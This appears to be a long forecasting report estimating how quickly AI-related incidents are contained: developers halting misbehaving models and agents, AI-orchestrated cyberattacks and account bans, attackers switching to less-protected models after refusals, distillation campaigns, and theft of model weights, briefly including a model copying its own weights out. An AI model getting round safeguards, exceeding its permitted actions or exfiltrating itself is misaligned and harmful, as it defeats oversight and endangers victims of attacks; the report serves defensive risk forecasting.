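A developer loses money and customers when it shuts a model down, so it has a reason to hesitate. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) complained that companies keep changing the criteria in their safety frameworks. They also judged that public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures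 were inadequate, arguing that one company pausing alone would not solve a collective problem.

The quick stops are evidence to the contrary, but in most of them the developer had little to lose. Anthropic lost some test results when it halted its evaluations. OpenAI had an older GPT-4o to fall back on, and public anger at Grok's posts gave xAI a commercial reason to act. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and that the order to withdraw the models might put investors off. Anthropic still complied within hours, but the law required it to, and it said publicly that it disagreed.

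None of these cases involves a developer choosing to withdraw its best-selling model on disputed evidence. If any developer has considered doing so and decided against it, the decision is probably not public. Commercial pressure therefore mostly affects how long it takes to authorise a withdrawal. It should add little delay when the harm is obvious or a government orders the withdrawal, but could add days or weeks when staff disagree about whether the harm is real.

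### A range for this case

In four of these incidents, a developer noticed a problem with its own model. Effective measures came within about a day for GPT-4o, Grok and Anthropic's evaluations, but OpenAI took 15 days to contain its agents, counting from the first formal response, or about 55 from the first sighting. A single bell curve fits this pattern badly, even on a logarithmic scale. It is better to combine two distributions, one for responses in which staff act promptly and the fix holds, and one for those in which staff dismiss the early signs or the fix fails:

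F(t) = (1 − s) × F_quick(t) + s × F_slow(t),

where s is the probability of a slow response.

These estimates are judgements based on these few cases, and they use a separate lognormal distribution for quick and slow responses, each with σ = 1.2. The median for quick responses is 6 hours, close to the times for Grok and for OpenAI's alert of 19 July. The median for slow ones is 14 days, somewhat less than OpenAI's actual time, because the best-known case is likely to be worse than a typical one. Under these assumptions, 80% of quick responses take between 1.3 and 28 hours, and 80% of slow ones take between 3 and 65 days.

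| Chance of a slow response | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 hours | 3.5 days |
| 25% | 10 hours | 19 days |
| 40% | 19 hours | 31 days |

The middle row, which assumes that one response in four is slow, is a reasonable starting point. It gives a 10% chance of containment within about an hour and a half, a 66% chance within a day and an 82% chance within a week. These times start when staff first have evidence of forbidden behaviour, and they assume the 14-day wait for recurrence described earlier. They cover only the developer's own systems, and victims may need several more days to replace stolen credentials, especially if the developer is slow to find them.

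Relying on published reports could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers seldom write reports about a model they stopped in five minutes, so the true median may be shorter than the published cases suggest. They may also not disclose slow responses that no outsider noticed, which would make the true tail longer.

The chance of a slow response affects the bad cases much more than the typical one. Moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies the median by less than three and the 90th percentile by nine. A forecaster could use the top row for a developer that has rehearsed its shutdown and shown that its staff pause first and investigate afterwards. The bottom row suits a developer that tests agents skilled at finding software flaws, relies on outside companies for its test environments, and leaves on-call staff to decide what counts as an incident.

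## Estimating how fast AI-assisted cyberattacks can be contained

When criminals or spies attack through an account with an AI developer, the developer can cut off their access to the model about as quickly as it can stop one of its own evaluations. But this does not remove them from the networks they have already entered. A forecast therefore needs to estimate both how long the developer takes to cut off the attackers after detecting the misuse and how long each victim takes to shut them out of its systems after learning of the intrusion. The incident is contained only when the attackers have lost access to every victim's systems.

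### Why a ban does not end an attack

An attack agent is ordinary software that sends the model a description of the situation, gets back the next step and carries it out. If the provider closes the account, the agent stops at its next request, so the first stage of containment can be over within minutes of the provider's decision.

Anything the agent has already set up keeps working without the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Claude created a hidden user account while extracting a victim's database. The attackers apparently then passed their access to other teams. Those teams may never have used Claude, so banning the attackers' Claude accounts might not have affected them.

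Attackers also prepare for victims to change their passwords. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters who created new credentials inside victims' systems to keep their access after a password reset. A Russian espionage group used scheduled jobs to automatically renew stolen login tokens and copy files from victims' cloud storage.

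Neither clock covers data the attackers have already copied. An extortionist who has lost all access can still publish it months later. Under a strict reading of "no further harm", such a theft would never count as contained, so forecasters should stop the clock when access ends and treat publication as a separate question.

### What Anthropic's cases show

Anthropic identified the earlier of its two best-known cases in June 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, stealing data and demanding ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation and built a new automated screening tool to find similar activity sooner. If the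 ban was that prompt, nearly all of the attacks must have begun before the discovery, which is when Anthropic's response time starts being measured.

The espionage campaign took longer to shut down. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, which hid the campaign until its sustained activity revealed it. Anthropic then spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The first ban may have come within hours, but the attackers could have kept some access for up to ten days. Anthropic probably spent most of that time finding the accounts.

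Stolen API keys make AI-assisted attacks harder to contain. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use the model, with the use billed to the customer. An attacker who steals one looks like a paying customer, and the provider can't revoke it without interrupting that customer's service. One key stolen by the ShinyHunters affiliates supported attacks on other organisations for about three weeks. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using a tool that rotated between them and mixed the attack traffic with the real owners' traffic.

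Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its ability to attack computer systems. A handful of people in a private online forum got access that same day, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. They were still using it, though not for cyberattacks, when Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating, and The Next Web reported that the company had found no sign of access beyond the contractor's environment.

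| Case | Time reported | What it measures | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Ban on discovery | Detection to ban | At least 17 targeted |
| Espionage, 2025 | About 10 days | Detection to the end of the investigation | About 30 targeted, a handful breached |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | About 3 weeks | Use of one stolen key | Several, including a French retail chain |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | About a month | The whole campaign | 42 targeted, at least 14 breached |
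| Mythos Preview, 2026 | At least 14 days | First access to press report | None known |

Only the top two rows measure time to containment. The others are partly or wholly dwell time. Anthropic may have learned of the Mythos access from the journalists. The cases suggest that a provider acts quickly once it has identified an account, but may take weeks to notice that an account or key is being misused.

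Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are also unusual. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, about two a day. Many of those bans were probably simple and quick. A forecaster estimating how long it would take to contain a serious campaign should still give more weight to the ten-day investigation than to those quick bans, because serious attackers tend to use several accounts.

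### Moving to another account or model

A banned attacker can come back through another account with the same provider. The clearest example is a distillation campaign rather than a cyberattack. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba distilled Claude through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. After the bans, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts they already had.

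Some attackers get replacement AI access from their victims. A Russian-speaking group broke into an AI vendor's test environment, took the vendor's API keys, and automatically switched its attacks to them. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days from the same infrastructure. Attackers can also buy stolen keys from criminal resellers, who replace each key as it runs out.

Attackers can also switch to a different model. Staff at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract cyberattack skills from Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards. They switched to an older Claude model and another US company's best model, which they judged less well protected. Attackers can also download open-weight models, which they can run without an account that could be banned. Hugging Face's investigators used one to interpret thousands of real attack commands, which suggests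 that such models can handle demanding security work, though analysing an attack is easier than carrying one out.

Switching takes some effort, because the attacker may have to pass an identity check, find a new way round the model's refusals, and adapt the software. Anthropic tries to make switching harder by linking suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and banning them together. But groups that save their work lose little. One Chinese-speaking group kept its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so it could have resumed its work from a new account.

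A ban probably delays a prepared group by minutes or hours, and an unprepared one by days. It is most disruptive when the attacker depends on one model. In 2025 Anthropic banned a ransomware seller who apparently couldn't write the encryption code without Claude, though even that seller could have tried a competitor's model. The published cases show that attackers switch, but not how many give up, so a forecaster shouldn't count a ban as containment without evidence that the attacks stopped.

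### How fast attackers move

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the interval between first entering a network and moving to another system on it. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software and monitors its customers' networks, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. The typical time was probably shorter than the average, because a few slow intrusions can raise an average. If a security team needs an hour to disable a stolen account, the intruder will usually have reached another system by then.

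| What the attackers did | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Took over an account and stole data (a fast case from 2026) | Under 5 minutes |
| Moved from the first system to a second (average, 2025) | 29 minutes |
| Began exploiting a WordPress flaw after its patch came out | About 90 minutes |
| Went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud | About 3 hours |
| Began exploiting a Linux flaw after its disclosure (a Belarus-linked group) | About 20 hours |
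| Collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations from one supplier | About 34 hours |

Human approval adds little to these times. In an example from Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. Extracting and sorting a database took another 2 to 6 hours, with 5 to 20 minutes of review.

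The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that an attack run almost entirely by agents can speed up sharply. SANS describes three days of probing that blended into the company's normal automated traffic. On the fourth day, the agents found one route that worked and turned it into many simultaneous attacks, issuing about 20,000 commands in all. SANS estimates that AI takes over accounts and moves between machines about 47 times as fast as human attackers do. That figure combines research from several organisations, and SANS sells training for such attacks, so it is better treated as a sign that AI is much faster than as a precise ratio.

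Attackers also quickly exploit newly published flaws. CrowdStrike's August report (2026) examined flaws with published exploit code, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. The true share may be lower, because any late attacks on flaws published in June would have fallen outside the period. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that this edition counted automated attacks for the first time, so its figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. CrowdStrike says the trend towards faster exploitation began before today's most capable AI models, although it expects those models to speed up the trend.

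Early activity after a flaw is disclosed often does little damage. In the first day after the Linux flaw was disclosed in April, about 94% of the events CrowdStrike saw were people testing the published code. An exploitation attempt is therefore weak evidence of a breach.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Attackers can study a patch to see what it fixes, so users have to install it before attackers have a working exploit. WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, released an emergency patch on Friday 17 July 2026, and attacks began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The security company Wordfence reports in *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) that it released a firewall rule the same day. A rule like this can block known attacks on sites that haven't installed the patch yet.

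In October researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language on which WordPress and many other systems depend. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details leaked before the planned announcement and that PHP released patches on 21 October. Google's security subsidiary Wiz estimated that the flaws affected 70% of the internet.

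Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, says mass activity began shortly after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day trying to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. The security analyst Sanabria said that routers and storage devices often contain PHP too, and advised patching public websites first.

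The feared wave of break-ins had not come by late October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* and Sanabria both reported confirmed exploitation but no mass attacks, and Sanabria knew of successful attacks only on decoy servers. Arghire reported mass activity, which is compatible with these findings if most of it was scans and failed attempts. The published exploits apparently didn't work, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Two security companies had working exploits but kept them private.

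Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. It is hard to tell, because patching and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws both reduced the number of break-ins. The global effort that Kerner (2026) describes in *PHP2Shell explained* may have protected the easiest targets before anyone had a reliable exploit. The case mainly shows that attempts to exploit a flaw can begin before it is disclosed, while widespread damage can take much longer. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, there could have been no such delay before widespread damage.

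On 23 November, 33 days after the patches were released, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. A site owner who declared the problem solved after 14 quiet days would have done so in early November, before this flaw was reported. There had also been an earlier chance to fix the original bug. A small group of PHP maintainers had known about it for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

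Patching closes the way in, but it doesn't remove an intruder already inside. After attackers exploited a flaw in the server software cPanel in spring 2026, webhosting.today (2026) described several footholds designed to survive both patches and password changes. It recommended moving to a clean installation, using backups made before the break-in. But the hacktivist in Anthropic's report had tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the attacker back in. An organisation that installed the PHP patches on 21 October would therefore still have had to check what had happened on its servers since the 17th.

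### What AI can speed up for defenders

AI can make such checks much faster. In its response to the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the order of the attack, list the credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The work took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

Hugging Face began the investigation with leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. SANS warns that arranging suitable computing capacity can take weeks, so an organisation that can't already run its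 own model could lose more time than AI saves. SANS advises teams to set up and approve a model they control before they need it.

Faster analysis shortens only part of a response. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company takes 12 hours to get the right people working, 72 hours of analysis to find out what the intruder reached, and 24 hours to revoke credentials and rebuild machines. If AI makes the analysis 12 times as fast, cutting it to 6 hours, the total falls from 108 hours to 42, which is only about 2.6 times as fast. Even instant analysis would save only 6 more hours.

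The remaining steps depend on people and preparation. Hugging Face's alerts reached nobody on call over the weekend, and better analysis would not have changed that. Better analysis also doesn't authorize a night-shift analyst to take a service offline, or get an administrator at a victim company to answer a stranger's warning. Replacing credentials can break systems that rely on them, so a company that has never replaced them all at once may hesitate to do so. SANS suggests that rebuilding systems from trusted code may sometimes be quicker than investigating them, in which case containment time depends on how long the rebuild takes.

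Anthropic's experience supports this. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the espionage campaign against 30 organisations. They might have taken much longer without it, but they still needed ten days to map the campaign.

Attackers can use the same tools to undo defenders' work. The Russian group's agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware, and when they did, the agents rewrote and redeployed it. If a victim removes only the versions its software recognises, the intruder may return with a new one before the victim has finished. Cutting off the attackers' credentials and connections is more reliable, because new code doesn't restore them.

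### A range for each clock

The estimates below are judgements based on the few cases above and the breach records discussed earlier. They apply to serious campaigns, not the routine misuse that a provider can end by closing one account.

| Clock | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider cuts off the campaign | 5 hours | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| One victim cuts off the attackers | 13 hours | 7 days | 3 months |
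| The last of five victims does so | 2.5 days | 3 weeks | 6 months |

The median for the provider lies between the immediate ban of 2025 and the ten-day investigation. The upper end allows for attackers who return using stolen keys or reserve accounts. The recorded time may still be too short, because a provider that fails to recognise a returning attacker will report containment too early.

The figures for a single victim fall within the range that breach records suggested, and Hugging Face's containment time of at most 58 hours is at about the 30th percentile. A company that has recently practised replacing all its credentials belongs towards the fast end, while one that first hears of the intrusion from an AI provider and has kept only a week of logs belongs towards the slow end.

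If each victim has probability F(t) of finishing by time t, and n victims respond independently, the probability that the last one has finished by then is F(t)ⁿ. The next table uses a lognormal distribution with the single-victim median and 90th percentile above, and assumes that all the victims learn of the attack on the same day.

| Victims | All contained within 30 days | Median time for the last one |
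|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 7 days |
| 5 | 27% | 66 days |
| 17 | 1% | 230 days |

Assuming that victims' response times are independent is too pessimistic. Victims of one campaign face the same methods and may get the same warning, so a fix that works for one will often work for the others. The three-week median for five victims is a compromise between the 7 days expected if response times were identical and the 66 expected if they were independent. It excludes the time the provider needs to identify and reach the victims, which was up to ten days in the espionage case.

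## Estimating whether stolen model weights can be contained

A thief who is shut out of a developer's network still has any files they already copied. So when someone steals a model's weights, a forecaster has to ask whether containment will happen at all before asking how long it will take.

### What it means to contain a file

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer won't find anything missing. The copy works as well as the original, and its holder can copy it again in minutes. The holder can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't cut off access by closing an account.

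Responders can contain a theft of model weights by stopping the transfer before a usable copy leaves, or by finding and destroying every copy that got out. If they can do neither, they can make the copies harder to use, which reduces the harm but does not contain the incident, because the holder can still run the model.

Encryption protects stolen weights only if the thief does not also get the key. The new keys that OpenAI began introducing after the July 2026 incident protect its stored checkpoints from later thieves, but someone who already has a file and its old key can still open it.

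### The transfer window

Weights are large, so moving them takes time. Network speeds are measured in bits per second and a byte is eight bits, so

transfer time = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second.

A terabyte (1 TB) therefore takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, and just over nine days at 10 megabits per second. Some models are larger. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The table assumes one byte per parameter for Kimi K3 and two for the largest version of LLaMA, a model family that Meta released in 2023.

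| Speed | LLaMA (130 GB) | 1 TB | Kimi K3 (2.8 TB) | Chance of stopping a 1 TB transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 37 minutes | Under 1% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 17 minutes | 2.2 hours | 6.2 hours | 13% |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.9 hours | 22 hours | 2.6 days | 63% |
| 10 megabits per second | 29 hours | 9.3 days | 26 days | 83% |

The last column is illustrative and assumes that staff receive an alert when a tenth of the file has gone, and then respond as fast as the earlier estimate for a developer stopping its own model, with one response in four slow. An automatic block would do much better. If the alert comes only after the transfer has finished, the chance is zero at any speed.

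When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. The controls can block unusual traffic. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had compromised much of its network would still find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being detected. It did not disclose the limits, and it acknowledged in its fuller report that the first version of its protections would almost certainly be imperfect. It designed the protections mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers.

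A limit on transfer speed does not stop an employee from carrying weights out on a disk. It also protects only the places that enforce it, so if a cloud company also hosts the model, a thief can try there. A thief might also send data slowly enough to avoid an alert, but at 1 megabit per second a terabyte takes about three months, which gives the developer more time to find the intruder by other means. Stopping the transfer partway still helps, because a thief normally can't run a model with half its weights missing.

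### Public leaks

Developers usually learn of a public leak quickly, but by then thousands of copies may exist. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

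Meta sent takedown requests to sites including Hugging Face and GitHub, and later that month GitHub disabled a tool that made the download easier. These actions removed some convenient ways to get the weights but did not affect existing copies. By 10 March, a programmer had published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old Mistral model. The copy carried a hidden watermark. Such marks can help a developer recognise its model and trace the source of a leak, but they don't stop anyone from using the model. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and the file stayed online.

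The largest known leak at an AI company in 2025 or 2026 involved source code rather than weights. On 31 March 2026, an Anthropic update to Claude Code accidentally included a file that pointed to the program's full source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes nearly 2,000 files, which people copied to GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the update and sent copyright notices, and by the next day GitHub had disabled more than 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic then narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies derived from it, as APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports.

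GitHub acted about as fast as anyone could expect. Its *DMCA Takedown Policy* can allow a user about one business day to make changes before GitHub disables a repository. But GitHub can't delete code that people have saved on their own computers. According to Fortune (2026), a smaller exposure of Claude Code's source had happened in February 2025, and Anthropic then took the public code down. Neither leak would let anyone run Claude without Anthropic, because the code connects to the model but does not contain its weights.

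### How soon leaked tools do harm

Leaked attack tools show how little time responders may have before others use a stolen file. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so they may have been stolen years before they were published. On 14 April 2017, the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. WannaCry used it 28 days after that release, and the destructive worm NotPetya used it after 74 days.

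Microsoft, reportedly warned by the NSA, had issued a patch a month before the group released EternalBlue. The patch protected any computer that installed it, even though nobody could recover the exploit. No single patch protects against a stolen AI model. Defenders could fix the software flaws the model is likely to find, but it can look for others or help with a different kind of attack.

Criminals can also build on leaked code long after its creators have stopped. The creators of Mirai, malware that took over cameras and home routers, published its source code on 30 September 2016. Three weeks later, other people used a version of Mirai to attack Dyn, a company that directed internet traffic, making many major websites unreachable. Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017. In October 2024, a botnet running a Mirai variant launched what was then the largest recorded attack of its kind, according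 to Cloudflare, which blocked it.

| What leaked | Early use by others | Attempt to limit it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, March 2023 | On laptops within about a week | Takedown requests | Copies stayed in circulation |
| EternalBlue, April 2017 | WannaCry after 28 days | Patch issued a month earlier | WannaCry's descendants still common in 2018 |
| Mirai source code, September 2016 | Attack on Dyn after 3 weeks | Authors prosecuted | Record attack by a variant after 8 years |
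| Claude Code source, March 2026 | Copied within hours | GitHub removed copies by the next day | Saved copies beyond GitHub's reach |

These examples are famous because people used what leaked. Other leaks may have attracted little interest. But responders did not recover every copy in any of these cases.

### Secret thefts

A thief who keeps the weights secret may hold only a few copies, which makes recovery more plausible than after a public leak. A government would want to keep a stolen model from its rivals, and a criminal might want to sell it to one buyer. But secrecy delays detection, and the thief can later publish the weights, as the Shadow Brokers did with stolen NSA hacking tools.

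Even when investigators know who the thief is, they can't easily establish how many copies exist. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022. In December 2023, Google noticed some later uploads and obtained a signed statement that Ding had deleted any confidential material. Ding had not told Google about more than 500 files uploaded earlier, so Google would have been wrong to accept the statement as proof of containment.

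A search found no public report of anyone stealing the complete weights of a leading developer's model in 2025 or 2026. The closest case was a break-in at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. It first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, but in a 9 November update it said the attackers had reached "incomplete model weights" belonging to a limited number of customers (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links this finding to the early October break-in.

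Fireworks may have known before 9 November, but 34 days passed between detection and disclosure. A thief limited to 10 megabits per second could have copied a model the size of Kimi K3 in that time. "Incomplete" might mean that the attackers reached only parts of the files, or that customers had not finished training the models, in which case a thief could perhaps run them.

Fireworks contained a second intrusion more quickly. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, attackers reached its development machines through a cloud supplier on 24 October, and the company detected and dealt with the intrusion the same day. It saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the company revoking credentials and strengthening its defences, but does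 not describe it recovering any stolen data. Measured by when the attackers lost access, the second intrusion was contained within a day, but they would still have any weights they had taken.

According to Fortune, the people who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 apparently used the model where it was hosted, so ending their access would not have required recovering any files.

### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

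Responders have sometimes reduced the use of a stolen tool without recovering its copies. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that companies use to test their defences by imitating an attacker. Criminals have used pirated copies for years, including in ransomware attacks on hospitals. In March 2023, Microsoft, Health-ISAC (a group that shares security information among healthcare organisations) and Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order that let them disrupt servers running these copies.

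Police joined the effort in June 2024 with an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. They gave internet companies in 27 countries a list of 690 addresses linked to criminal use, and the companies had taken down 593 by the end of the week. In March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years. The average time between finding a malicious server and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

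An 80% fall in two years, if steady, is a half-life of about 45 weeks, compared with 77 weeks for Conficker. But the fall in attacks may have been smaller, because criminals can switch to other tools, and someone with a pirated copy on disk can set it up on a new server.

The campaign worked because Cobalt Strike normally communicates with a control server over the internet, where researchers can recognise it. A criminal who sold access to a stolen AI model would be similarly exposed, because the developer could buy access and check the model's answers for a watermark. A government that ran the model in its own data centre to analyse documents or write malware would leave no comparable evidence. Suppression is therefore most promising against resellers who need public customers and rented computers.

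### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without stealing the weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this by generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

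Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not say whether it caught the other two campaigns while they were active, or give start and end dates for any of the three, so time to containment can't be calculated from its account. As in the Alibaba campaign, the operators replaced banned accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, reports that they did so within hours.

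Seven months later, US agencies were still warning about distillation. In a joint advisory of 8 September, they named six Chinese companies, including these three, and said the activity dated back to at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The campaigns had therefore continued for more than 20 months with no known end, although Anthropic had banned many individual accounts.

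Early detection still helps, because distillation is gradual. Someone who loses access halfway through has only half the training material and may end up with a weaker model. But the provider can't recall the answers it has already sent, and once a competitor has trained a model on them, responders have another set of weights to contain. It is also hard to measure how much the competitor has gained. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) cites Michael Kratsios, a White House official, as saying the campaigns help foreign developers release models that appear to match US ones at a fraction of the cost. But matching a US model on some tests is weaker evidence of having its capabilities than possessing the original weights would be.

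### Whether scarce chips limit the harm

A thief needs suitable computers as well as the file. An Nvidia H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 2.8 TB model takes at least 20 of them. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the thief would need three servers. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting all 24 chips would cost about $1,700 a day.

This would deter most hobbyists, but not a company or a well-funded criminal group. Criminals also steal computing services. Greig cites cases from Mandiant in which attackers ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day on stolen AI accounts. Someone who stole weights would need access to chips rather than to someone else's model, but the same groups already break into cloud accounts.

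Chip scarcity mostly limits how many copies of a stolen model a government can run. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Even a small part of that 14% would be enough to run a stolen model, though perhaps not to offer it to hundreds of millions of users. Chip scarcity therefore justifies a lower estimate of the harm per day, but not a lower probability that the thief keeps the weights.

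### How quickly a stolen model loses its advantage

A better reason to expect limited harm is that comparable models soon become available. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, so anyone who wanted a Meta model could then legally download a newer one. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the best US ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think open publication is narrowing the gap.

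The time for which the stolen model remains better than a free one is roughly

advantage left at detection = lag − model's age at theft − time the theft goes undetected.

Suppose open-weight models are seven months behind, a thief takes a model one month after its release, and the developer finds out three months later. The thief then has three months left before open-weight models catch up. A recovery operation that takes six months would come too late to prevent the extra harm from this theft.

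The calculation has several weaknesses. An average lag may hide a larger gap in a dangerous skill such as breaking into computers. A thief who takes an unreleased model gets a longer lead, and can use the model to train a successor or extract answers without the developer being able to cut off access by closing an account. If Chinese developers rely on distillation as heavily as the US agencies believe, preventing it would slow them down, which could lengthen the lag and make stolen weights valuable for longer.

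Once free models match the stolen one, the theft stops causing additional harm. The absolute danger doesn't fall, because the thief can still do everything the model allowed and now many other people can too. A forecaster should estimate the date when free models will catch up separately and not record it as containment.

### The chance that nobody recovers the weights

The most important number to forecast is the probability that responders never recover the weights. It depends on q, the chance that they stop the transfer before a usable copy leaves, and r, the chance that they later find and destroy every copy if one does leave:

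P(never recovered) = (1 − q) × (1 − r).

The estimates below are judgements, and they apply only to incidents that the developer detects.

| Type of incident | Transfer stopped (q) | Every copy later destroyed (r) | Never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leak | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Secret theft by a criminal or employee | 30% | 15% | 60% |
| Secret theft by a state | 15% | 2% | 83% |

The 30% figure is well below the table's results for slow connections because many alerts will come late or not at all. Police may be able to seize a criminal's or employee's devices before the files spread, but they can rarely seize a foreign government's. In all three rows, the median time to containment is "never". For a theft by a criminal or employee, F(t) would rise to 30% during the transfer window, which may last hours or days, then rise slowly to 40% over the following months or years.

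Scoring a forecast requires a deadline. Forecasters could estimate the probability that, within two years of the theft being detected, the developer or a government will report that responders stopped the transfer or destroyed every known copy. They would score the outcome as "not recovered" if nobody made such a report, or if another copy surfaced after the report but before the deadline. Governments may keep some successful operations secret, so this rule would count a few recoveries as failures.

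Under these assumptions, preventing a copy from leaving matters more than improving recovery. If a criminal or employee stole the weights, doubling r to 30% would reduce the chance of never recovering them from 60% to 49%. Doubling q to 60% would reduce it to 34% and bring the median time to containment within the transfer window. The same would be true if the model had copied its own weights out, although responders would also have to deal with what the copies did next.

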